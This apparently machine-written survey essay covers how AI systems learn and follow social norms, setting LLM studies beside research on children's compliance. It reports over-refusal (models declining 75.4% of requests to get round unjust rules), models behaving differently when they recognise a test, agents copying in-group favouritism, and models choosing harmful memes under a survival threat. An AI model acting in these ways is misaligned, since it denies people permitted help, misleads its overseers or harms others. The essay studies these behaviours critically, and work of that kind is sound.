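Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, compared models from most major providers with a nationally representative human sample. The study used moral foundations theory, Haidt's view that morality rests on several concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Most models rated breaches of mere social norms as barely wrong. They rated breaches of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than people did, and breaches of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less wrong. The models separate moral from conventional breaches, but they draw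 the line closer to Turiel's definition than the human sample did.

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged harmless taboo acts, such as a family eating its dead dog, much as people do, though slightly more leniently. The models may have learned these judgments from discussions of the dog story, which has been a standard example in psychology for three decades.

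In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested whether 14 small and medium-sized open models have separate internal mechanisms for moral judgment. They wrote pairs of short, slightly different phrases, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Some pairs differed morally, others in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, and others in how good a thing was. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 whose ratings matched the intended category.

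Each model had to continue a phrase ending in "is morally" or just "is". The researchers studied attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier words. They copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into its paired version and measured how far the model's answer moved. They had already picked out the ten heads in each model that most clearly influenced moral answers. If these heads specialised in morality, they should have accounted for a larger share of the total effect on moral pairs than on pairs about manners or prudence.

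Removing the attention heads weakened the models' preference for the better version by a fifth to a quarter, and by as much for other norms as for moral ones. The share for moral pairs equalled the share for other norms when the prompt included the word "morally", and was 0.90 times as large when it didn't. Even so, when asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model favoured the human raters' category in 81% to 92% of cases. In seven of the eight models tested, interfering with the internal signal for the moral category weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%.

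So the models hold information about which kind of standard applies, but use little of it when they judge an act. An engineer who wants to catch harmful norms therefore shouldn't rely on a model's verdict of "wrong", which may reflect bad manners as easily as cruelty. It would be better to ask the model separately which kind of standard applies. The phrases were short, though, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), so frontier models may work differently.

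### Picking up a bad example

A model that can identify an unfair practice may still adopt it. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested this with societies of eight agents, split into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The agents divided points among themselves over ten rounds. In some experiments, Chen replaced these rounds with an invented record, then asked each agent to divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent could also keep some of the points. The table shows, for six of the 18 models, how many more points agents gave their own group than the other.

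| Model | Record shows each group favouring itself | Record shows even splits | Record shows the agent's group favouring the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.06 | 0.20 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.62 | 0.22 | −8.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

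Most models copied what others did in the records, whether or not it was fair. The records included no punishment, so the examples alone were enough to produce the copying.

GPT-6 Astra's results show that a model can behave fairly among fair agents without being committed to fairness. When agents created their own history, it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. Chen points out that it began each game with an even split and then saw other copies of itself doing the same. When it was instead given a history of favouritism, it favoured its own group too.

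Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism. It came closest to the selectiveness of a child who resists selfish peers. The experiment can't show whether Opus judged favouritism to be unfair or just tends towards generosity. It is also limited because favouritism over points is a mild wrong.

Chen also tested how agents treat a member of their own group who is caught cheating. Most were willing to give up a point to disavow the cheater. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share of agents that disavowed the cheater fell by 56 to 81 percentage points in three models, to 44% in GPT-4.1, 42% in GPT-4o and 8% in o3. In most of the models tested, agents also rated their attachment to the group lower after it excused the cheating. In GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o3, then, the group's tolerance stopped most agents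 from disavowing the cheater but did not win their approval.

Pressure can also come from a conversation. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) uses 2,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with agreed answers, to test whether social pressure moves models towards those answers or away from them. A model that yields equally in both directions is responding to the pressure rather than the merits, a problem the paper's subtitle calls "directional blindness".

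Other kinds of pressure have similar effects. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten models chose memes to post, and prompts told some agents that their economic survival was at risk. Under this threat, every model picked the most harmful category more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. Frontier models also mentioned the harm far less often in their reasoning. Yet when models judged the same memes on their own, they called them harmful 88% of the time. The models could usually recognise the harm, so teaching that skill won't be enough to stop a model from complying. The threat was an incentive rather than a norm, but a group that excludes dissenters creates much the same incentive.

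### A prior against harmful rules

Designers could make a learner require more evidence before it accepts a harmful norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner gave each of its candidate rules a prior probability of 5%. Suppose a designer lowers that prior to 1 in 10,000 for any rule that hurts somebody, and each observation is twice as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. The learner then needs 18 observations to become 95% sure of a harmful rule, compared with 9 for an ordinary one.

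So with this prior, the learner needs nine more observations to accept a harmful norm. This helps when a coincidence looks like a ban on helping someone, but a group that really does have a cruel norm will keep supplying evidence until the learner accepts it.

A prior against harmful norms also makes an agent slower to believe that such norms exist. If a warehouse punishes workers who report injuries, an assistant that resists believing this will give a worker dangerous advice. An agent's knowledge that a norm exists should be separate from its willingness to follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's formula allows for this because it gives each norm a cost, C(v), that the agent incurs by breaking it. If designers set that cost to zero for harmful norms, the agent could learn that the norms exist and warn people about them without being motivated to comply. Someone would still have to decide which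 norms are harmful.

### Fixed constraints

Another approach is to put a small set of fixed rules above everything the system learns. The system would follow local norms only where they don't conflict with these rules, such as a ban on humiliating people. Unlike a prior, a fixed rule holds up under pressure and can't be overridden by any number of examples. But designers have to write the rules before they know the cases. A ban on helping anyone hit another person would stop a robot from assisting a boxing coach, and a ban on humiliation might miss a seating rule that humiliates nobody in particular.

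Constraints can also lead a model to uphold bad rules. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, collected responses from 18 model configurations to people who wanted help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the 14,650 requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reasons against the rule, but they often still didn't help. Some caution is sensible, because a model usually has only the user's account of the rule. But a system that respects every rule would also uphold the group's exclusion of the new girl.

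Safety training may also, more subtly, make models less likely to recommend acting on harm, even when they identify it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four models' advice on 11,565 posts from an online relationship forum with the advice its users endorsed. The models used words such as "gaslighting" about as often as people did. But where users advised leaving or refusing, the models' replies tended to affirm that the writer deserved respect, or to suggest reflection and better communication. The users aren't necessarily right, since they hear one side of each quarrel and don't live with the results. Still, if one company's models answer millions of people, many of them may adopt the models' threshold for acting on harm.

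### Reasoning about welfare

A system could instead work out whom a norm helps and hurts. Let p be the probability that the norm is real, M the harm of breaking a real norm (mainly the trouble and offence it causes) and H the harm that compliance does to others. Following an unnecessary custom, such as tapping a jar, costs something only if the custom turns out not to exist. A cruel norm does its damage whether or not it is real, so the system should comply only if

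pM > H

If excluding the new girl does 20 units of harm and playing with her would upset the group by 9, no amount of evidence that the norm is real can justify excluding her. A low prior could not guarantee this, because enough evidence would outweigh it. But the same formula lets a group get its way by punishing dissenters more harshly. If that raises M, the harm of breaking the norm, to 50, the system should comply whenever p, the probability that the norm is real, is above 0.4. A fixed constraint would still rule out excluding her, which is one reason to combine it with the formula.

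Welfare reasoning is also limited by how well the system predicts effects, some of which are hard to see. A cook who judged the ash in the maize by its visible effects would have left it out. It is also unclear how well current models reason about welfare. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) compares predicting people's moral verdicts with predicting their answers to arithmetic problems, where a perfect predictor would reproduce common mistakes without understanding any mathematics. In MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, GPT-4 matches graduate students on the Defining Issues Test, which measures the kinds of reasons people rely on in moral dilemmas. But the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) finds that such scores fall considerably when researchers change the language or wording.

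### Whose idea of harm

Each of these designs needs a view of what counts as harm, and the models' own view isn't neutral. The same review reports that language models tend to avoid harm, favour fairness and reproduce Western norms. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study that compared models' estimates of moral values with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries and found that the models underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. A filter built on such a model might allow rules that a community considers degrading and block others that its members value.

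A household might have a rule against bringing blasphemous books to the table. One designer would call this a harmless house rule, another would call it a restriction on the guests' freedom, and the family may think the books themselves do harm. Moral foundations theory would put the family's concern under sanctity, which most models in Kirgis's study weighted less than people did. An assistant can keep the books off the table without deciding who is right, but it has to take a side if the family asks it to report a daughter who reads them in her room.

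The designs differ in how easily the family can dispute the side the assistant takes. The family can read a written constraint and argue with it. A prior is a set of numbers inside the learner, and a model's sense of harm comes from its training, so the family would discover either one only from what the assistant did. An assistant that declines to enforce a rule could at least name the person it thinks the rule would hurt, which would give the family something specific to answer.

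## Why a learner complies, and how AI systems differ from children

Suppose a daughter reads books in her room that her parents forbid at the dinner table. She may keep them off the table because she accepts the rule or because her parents would be angry, and her behavior at dinner doesn't show which. When her parents are out, she has a reason to follow the rule only if she accepts it. Similarly, when an AI assistant follows every rule while people are watching, an engineer can't tell from its behavior why it does so or whether it would continue unobserved.

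### What a child does when the mother leaves the room

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska calls it committed compliance when a child adopts its mother's request as its own and carries it out eagerly. She calls it situational compliance when the child cooperates half-heartedly, and only while the mother keeps up the pressure.

Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa from the age of 14 months, and 101 were still taking part at 45 months. In one task, mothers asked their children to put away many toys scattered over the floor. In the other, mothers told their children not to touch the attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach.

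Coders judged the child's behaviour in 30-second segments. They coded compliance as committed if the toddler went from one pile to the next without prompting, or looked at the shelf, said "no touch" and turned away. They coded it as situational if the toddler started playing whenever the mother stopped prompting, or let go of a forbidden toy but soon hovered round the shelf again. The table gives the average share of segments of each kind, and the remaining segments were forms of non-compliance.

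| Age | Tidying: committed | Tidying: situational | Forbidden shelf: committed | Forbidden shelf: situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 14% | 14% | 40% | 9% |
| 22 months | 21% | 27% | 78% | 9% |
| 33 months | 21% | 31% | 90% | 4% |
| 45 months | 29% | 32% | 85% | 4% |

The researchers sent the mothers out to see what the children did unsupervised. At 33 and 45 months, the mother asked the child to finish tidying and left for five minutes. At every age, she also repeated the ban on the shelf, gave the child a dull sorting job and went next door for eight minutes. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three toys and left, which presumably made the ban harder to obey.

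At 45 months, children who had complied more willingly with their mothers (committed compliance) also tidied more when alone, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation for situational compliance was −0.04. Across all ages and both tasks, 12 of the 24 correlations for committed compliance were significantly positive. None of the 24 for situational compliance were, and two were significantly negative.

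Children whose mothers used more force or threats tended to comply less willingly and to keep the rules less well when alone, but the link between willing compliance and keeping the rules alone remained when the researchers took the mothers' use of power into account. Temperament is harder to rule out as an explanation. More fearful children complied more willingly with the ban on the shelf, though not with the request to tidy. Children who were good at holding back an impulse also complied more willingly with the ban. A timid child may turn away from the shelf because the situation makes them nervous, and would then do the same when alone.

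Kochanska and Aksan report in *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* that committed compliance in toddlers predicted how well they had internalised rules at preschool age, while situational compliance did not. In *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization*, Kochanska tested whether this is because children who comply willingly come to see themselves as good, and this view then guides what they do. Among 74 children, the data supported this explanation only for boys, and only for prohibitions.

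Kochanska and Aksan (2006), in *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation*, regard willingness to comply as a lasting trait and the earliest form of conscience. Children who complied willingly were also more eager to imitate their mothers during teaching, which fits the idea of a trait. But in the 2001 study, children who tidied willingly were hardly more likely than others to leave the shelf alone willingly. So the evidence better supports a willingness to follow particular kinds of request than a general respect for rules.

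### Following a norm because it is ours

In these studies the child's willingness is directed at one person, whereas Marco Schmidt and Michael Tomasello explain norm-following by the child's tie to a group. *Young children enforce social norms* argues that preschoolers correct other people because they increasingly identify with their cultural group and want to preserve its ways. On this view, a child understands a rule as "how we do it", follows it as part of belonging to the group, and sees a member who breaks it as letting the group down.

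This would explain why three-year-olds corrected mistakes in a game when their own group made them but not when outsiders did, and why children at a pretend tea party gave up their favourite snack more readily for a custom "at Duke" than for one person's wish. It also predicts that a child who identifies with a group will keep its customs when alone, because she is still a member, and may drop them when she leaves the group for good.

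Some findings don't fit well with the idea that children comply because they identify with a group. Five-year-olds protested about games they had invented alone, where they had no group's customs to defend. And if toddlers already identified with a wider group, we would expect those who complied willingly with their mothers to cooperate with other adults too. But Kochanska and colleagues found only a modest correlation (0.23) between willing compliance with mothers and cooperation with other adults at 33 months. A child may first want to please particular people and only later come to care about a group's customs.

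### When nobody punishes any more

Agents like those in the berry simulation keep a taboo only because breaking it lowers their reward. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by breaking a rule and loses 20 if it is punished. It does best to comply as long as the chance of punishment is above 5%. If the punishers leave, it does best to break the rule every time, even if everyone else still cares about it. An agent still in training has to break the rule a few times before it learns that it won't be punished, and an agent whose training has ended goes on as before.

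Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents have a built-in penalty for breaking a norm. The penalty is the agent's confidence that the norm exists, multiplied by a number of points that the designers set. If an agent is 95% confident and the designers set 2 points, it would lose 1.9 points by breaking the rule and gain 1, so it complies whether or not anyone punishes it.

An agent of this kind still has to notice when a group has dropped a norm. A breach that other people see and ignore is a better sign of this than the absence of punishment, because nobody gets punished when everybody complies. Suppose a group objects to 80% of the breaches it sees while it holds a norm, and to none after it has dropped the norm. Each ignored breach then divides the odds that the group still holds the norm by five. After one, the agent's confidence falls from 95% to 79%, and it still complies. After two, its confidence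 is 43%, it would lose only 0.86 points by a breach, and it stops complying. It would learn nothing from its own secret breaches. A ban on hitting shouldn't lapse in this way, because its force doesn't come from the group.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell distinguish normative competence, the ability to foresee and avoid sanctions, from normative compliance, which means keeping to a community's standards even when a breach would probably go unpunished. They propose measuring compliance by "sanction regret", the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what it would commit if it followed the group's norms, with later acts counting for less. Without that discount, an agent that commits seven such acts when it would have committed two by following the norms has a regret of five, even if nobody saw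 any of them. An agent that breaks rules only when it can get away with it would be highly competent and still have high regret.

Only an observer who knows all the rules and sees every act could calculate this number, so it is easier to use in a simulation than in an office. An agent that always followed a cruel rule would also get a perfect score.

Psychologists test children's motives with games that reward cheating. In one such game, from *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control*, four-and-a-half-year-olds have to guess which toy animals are under scarves, without peeking or using more than one fingertip. They then spend three minutes alone with a puzzle that nobody can solve without breaking the rules. Researchers could give an AI agent a comparable task, with a goal it can reach only by breaking a rule and no penalty for breaking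 it. However, some current models behave differently when they identify a situation as a test, so a model's behavior in such a task may not match its behavior in ordinary use.

### How a model's position differs from a child's

A three-year-old learns the norms of one household and perhaps one nursery, and can think of both as "ours". An AI model may draft a sermon, answer a bank's customers and tutor a class at the same time, for groups whose norms conflict. Adults also switch between the rules of several groups, but they are members of those groups, whereas a model has no obvious "we". Giving it one could do harm. Chen's agents, split into groups such as Blue and Gold, mostly favoured their own group once they saw others doing so, and an assistant that identified with the bank's staff might treat customers as outsiders.

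Where an AI system stores what it has learned matters because it serves so many groups. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words and apply by keeping them in mind, from implicit norms, which experience has built into long-term memory. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are the text in its prompt and its trained weights. A dress code in one shop's prompt affects only that shop's conversations, but if the developer trains the model on those conversations, the dress code may affect the advice it gives everyone.

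A child's mistakes about norms also affect fewer people. Suppose 10,000 households each have a learner with a 5% chance of misunderstanding some common rule. If the learners are children who make their mistakes independently, about 500 will get the rule wrong, and each will soon meet a playmate who got it right. If they are copies of one model that always make the same mistake, the average is still 500, but there is a 95% chance that no household is affected and a 5% chance that all 10,000 are. In the second case, no copy has the rule right, so none can correct the others. Real copies would fall somewhere between the independent and identical cases, because each has different conversations. However, a developer who finds the mistake can correct every copy with one update.

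Children depend on the people who correct them. Kochanska and Aksan describe toddlers as starting out "almost totally dependent on external regulation", and the mother who tells a child not to touch a shelf also feeds that child. The quality of the relationship seems to matter. In their *Mother-Child Mutually Positive Affect, the Quality of Child Compliance to Requests*, children who shared good moods with their mothers showed high levels of committed compliance. A model doesn't depend on its users in this way, and a user who scolds it can't rely on attachment to make the scolding matter. The developer has far more power over a model than any parent has over a child, but is usually absent when the model breaks a household's rule.

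A child's dependence on its parents also protects its independence, because parents usually want a child who can eventually disagree with them. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance*, a meta-analysis, notes that some refusal is a normal part of a child's growing autonomy. Few companies would see an AI assistant's refusal of customers' requests that way.

Finally, a child hears perhaps tens of millions of words before starting school, whereas developers train large models on trillions. The training text describes thousands of communities, so a model can often infer a norm that a child would have to be shown. But the same training can mislead the model when a local rule is unusual. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate how much norms differ between societies. Children also have little power while they are learning. A toddler who misunderstands a rule may spill some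 juice, but an AI agent with access to a company's bank account can do serious damage on its first day.

### Agents that join living systems of norms

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents that can work out a community's norms as they go and help to uphold them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer by price, quality and reliability. A local official urges it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. Another supplier has won a court judgment against the retailer over unpaid bills and wants the money before delivering more. A salesperson's emails contain insults about a racial group. The agent's instructions don't say how to handle these situations, and nobody could write instructions to cover every such case.

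People fill these gaps by judging what their community will accept. The three researchers think agents must learn to make this judgment too, when they act, because communities disagree and change their minds. They also want agents to help with enforcement. A seller who ignores court orders loses business when buyers avoid him. If AI buyers replace human ones and don't avoid him, he has less reason to obey the courts.

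If the official in the researchers' example went on to punish retailers that ignored him, an agent that learned only from sanctions would learn to obey him. The researchers want agents to respond to fair punishment, but something other than the punishment has to determine what is fair. They propose new public bodies called Model Specification Institutions. In these, citizens' assemblies, experts or juries, chosen by democratic procedures rather than by AI companies, would write standards, keep them up to date and answer agents' questions while the agents work. The researchers concede that without clear outside guidance, even a competent agent would struggle with these cases.

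### Appropriateness as learned, local and changeable

Leibo and colleagues explain behaviour as pattern completion and hold that people mostly act automatically, doing what fits the situation. What fits depends on who is acting and where. A joke about one's own family may be fine when the same joke about a friend's family would offend. The content of most norms is arbitrary, and it can change quickly, through drift or a court ruling.

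The theory is about people, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. If it is right, no single list of values could make an assistant behave appropriately everywhere, and designers should expect to keep adjusting the assistant to each setting. The theory also predicts a different response when punishment stops. A person who follows a norm out of habit would keep following it until new examples suggested a different pattern, rather than break it at once or weigh the disadvantages of following it.

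The theory treats even what counts as a good reason as a local norm, since some disciplines rely on logical argument and others on narrative. This makes it hard to say on what basis an assistant could object to a group's cruelty. The theory does allow for dissent, because people belong to overlapping communities and can criticise one by the standards of another. An assistant with access to many communities' standards could do the same, but its designers would have to decide which standards should count.

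### Cultural technologies rather than children

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks the comparison with children is a mistake. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), she, Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, a model can pass on what people have written about queuing, much as a library does, without having learned the norm itself.

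Children, in contrast, find things out by acting on the world. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik asked children, adults and language models to choose an object for an unusual task, such as drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with drawing, but a teapot works better because its round bottom can be traced. The language models of the time did worse than people on these tasks. Models have improved greatly since then and the gap may have closed, but the argument doesn't depend on it. A toddler who touches a forbidden shelf and watches its mother's face is running an experiment, whereas a model trained on text has only read about such experiments.

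If Gopnik and her co-authors are right, society should govern models the way it governs other powerful technologies, through editors, regulators and professional standards, instead of trying to raise them well. This view fits a chatbot better than an agent that acts and then sees how people respond. In more than half of the NormGym test episodes, Claude Opus 5 reached its goals without breaking a hidden rule, which a library could not do. But Evans, one of Gopnik's co-authors, also helped write Leibo and colleagues' theory, so he seems to see no contradiction between calling models a technology and using them to describe how people follow norms.

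### Written law and principles

Others would rather have AI systems follow written rules. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that agents should refuse to break the law even when the people they work for tell them to. Constitutional AI applies a similar idea to principles that a developer writes. People can read a written rule before it affects them and campaign to change it, and it applies equally to customers who shout and those who don't. It also suits a system that serves many groups at once, because the system doesn't have to belong to any of them. Some experimental evidence supports this approach too, since GPT-5.6 Sol did far better in NormGym when researchers simply told it the rule.

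The usual objection to relying on law is that written rules are incomplete. No law covers how close to stand in a queue or what to say to a colleague whose father has died. Rules may also be unjust, and models already refuse too readily to help people get round them when they are. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell add that laws work only because people expect each other to respect them, so a system can't follow the law well without understanding the society around it. Supporters of relying on law can reply that courts fill gaps and legislatures change laws, so following the law doesn't mean following a fixed list of rules.

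The two sides are closer in practice than they sound, since the proposed institutions would write standards and settle disputes much as legislatures and courts do. But the two sides would still disagree about some cases. If every retailer in a town ignores court judgments for small sums and nobody minds, an agent that follows the law would still pay a supplier who won such a judgment, while an agent that only predicts punishment would not. An agent of the kind Hadfield and her co-authors want would have to decide whether the town's practice or the court's judgment reflects the community's norms.

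### Newcomers that copy too much

*Reading the Room*, the October 2026 paper by Wynn and colleagues, tests the ability these researchers want agents to have, and Hadfield is a co-author. A newcomer agent running on a small model, Gemma 3 4B, discussed 50 exam questions with two agents that followed a hidden rule. It mostly watched at first and mostly took part later. In most versions, an added component, often running on a larger model, edited the newcomer's replies to fit the rule.

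The best of these components rewrote each draft to resemble the other agents' messages, without stating a rule, and the newcomer then followed the rule about 61% of the time. Another component wrote down what it took the rule to be and then applied it, which succeeded 63% of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 12% with GPT-5 nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. With Qwen3 8B and the rewriting component, the newcomer began its replies with the made-up word "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A learner that had learned the rule "start with this word" would have done about equally well on both. The exact figures for single rules are uncertain, because the paper gives two different averages, 79% and 55%, for the rule about including a check mark.

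Components that wrote down the rule often added the other agents' personal habits to it. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning bolt, but the written version also required a star and the words "side" and "velmish". More accurate descriptions of the true rule were not associated with less copying of habits.

The instructions may explain part of these results. The newcomer without an added component was told to restart the conversation if others avoided it, but not that a rule existed. The component that wrote down the rule was told that the others followed some criterion and became unhelpful when somebody didn't, so some of its advantage may come from this hint. The rewriting component was told to match the patterns in the transcripts, so it was following instructions when it copied the habits in them. Copying is more informative in the components that compared accepted replies with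 refused ones, which copied somewhat less.

Each camp can find support in the paper. For Hadfield and her co-authors, it identifies a missing skill that researchers can measure and work on. Gopnik could point out that these systems reproduce a community's style without grasping what it enforces. Anyone who prefers written rules can note that the two established agents had the rule in their prompts and didn't have to guess it. Leibo and colleagues' theory would predict copying, and people over-imitate too. But in that theory sanctions also change which behaviour seems to fit, and the refusals had too little of that effect. Most of the models were small and the only task was answering exam questions, so larger models might do better on other tasks.

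The experiment can't show why newcomers comply, because they always received the other agents' reasoning when they did. To find out, the researchers could have the group start answering everyone, whether or not they follow the rule. This would remove an outside reason to comply, as Kochanska did by sending the mothers out of the room. A newcomer that kept saying "brimble" might still only be repeating its own earlier messages, so the test should also include a second newcomer that openly drops the word and gets a full reply.

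Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask whether the group would still have refused a reply if one feature had been removed or added. A newcomer that had seen one enforced rule and three habits could find out by leaving out a different one in each reply and copying the other three. It would identify the rule within four replies and get the silent treatment only once.
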